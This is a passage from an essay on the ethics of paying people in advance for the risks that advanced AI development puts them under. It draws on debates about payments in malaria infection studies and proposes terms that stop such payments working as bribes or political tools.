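Keeping payments low to avoid tempting people into a risk protects them only if they can avoid the risk by refusing. A woman who turns down a drug trial because the pay is low does not take the drug. If a payer withholds $1,000 a year from the mother in Azerbaijan, she faces the same danger from AI with half the income she could have had.

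Medical ethicists have faced a similar problem in studies that deliberately infect volunteers with a disease. *Ethical considerations around volunteer payments in a malaria human infection study*, about a study in Kenya, warns that people in need can find generous benefits hard to refuse, but that inadequate ones may exploit them. Researchers can save money by choosing poor places where small payments look attractive, which is called ethics dumping. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* describes a view that researchers can address each danger of payment separately without removing the payment. On this view, even high pay is acceptable if the study is otherwise ethical.

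That condition is harder to meet for AI, because no ethics committee has approved the risk. But the case for paying doesn't depend on the risk being acceptable. If the quarry owner had no right to start blasting, he would owe Marta more for the danger he had already put her in, and she would still be entitled to demand that he stop.

Al and colleagues argue that small incentives don't exploit people, because nobody has a claim to an incentive. They accept that low compensation can be exploitative, because people have a claim to payment for their burdens. An early payment is compensation, so the reason for capping incentives doesn't apply to it, but it can be exploitative if it is too low.

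### Terms that limit the inducement

A payer can stop the money from working as a bribe by making it unconditional. A recipient could then join a protest or vote for a ban on advanced AI without affecting what she receives.

She also shouldn't have to give up any legal claims. If an accident injures her and she survives, she should be able to sue the company as though it had never paid her. Subtracting the early payment from the damages would make her give up part of her claim, because the payment was for exposing her to danger and the damages would be for the injury. The company shouldn't be able to present a cashed cheque as evidence that she consented, since refusing the cheque would not have made her any safer.

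Other terms would make the payment harder to use as a political tool. Everyone in similar circumstances should get the same amount, with nothing extra for places where people are fighting a data centre. An independent body could distribute the money, so that the company couldn't cut off its critics. Anthropic has said none of its fund's money will go to lobbying or political donations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public* (2026). That doesn't prevent gifts to the public from winning support for the company.

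Cash is better than shares for this purpose, because its value doesn't depend on how AI companies do. But if a ban on development would end the mother's $1,000 a year along with the danger, she would have a reason to oppose it, because it would halve her income. One solution is to pay a lump sum for each period of risk and never ask for it back. Another is to promise payments for a fixed number of years whether or not development continues. The second would need funding that a ban couldn't cut off, such as money the developer had already handed over.

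No set of terms can stop people from feeling grateful or less angry, so early payment can weaken opposition to AI development even if nobody has to do anything to receive it. This remains an objection to early payment, because that opposition may be what keeps the risk down. Fairness requires paying everyone at risk, which makes the effect harder to avoid because, according to Mint, a gift's strategic value comes from reaching everyone.

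Some of the drop in opposition would be reasonable. If Marta was angry partly because a few investors were going to keep all the gains, an early payment gives her less to be angry about. But it doesn't make the AI system safer, and Mother Jones calls the share gifts "a misdirect" because they leave companies to police themselves. Marta is less likely to mistake the payment for a settlement if she knows how little of her expected loss it covers. The payer should tell her this when it sends the money, and someone other than the developer should estimate the risk.
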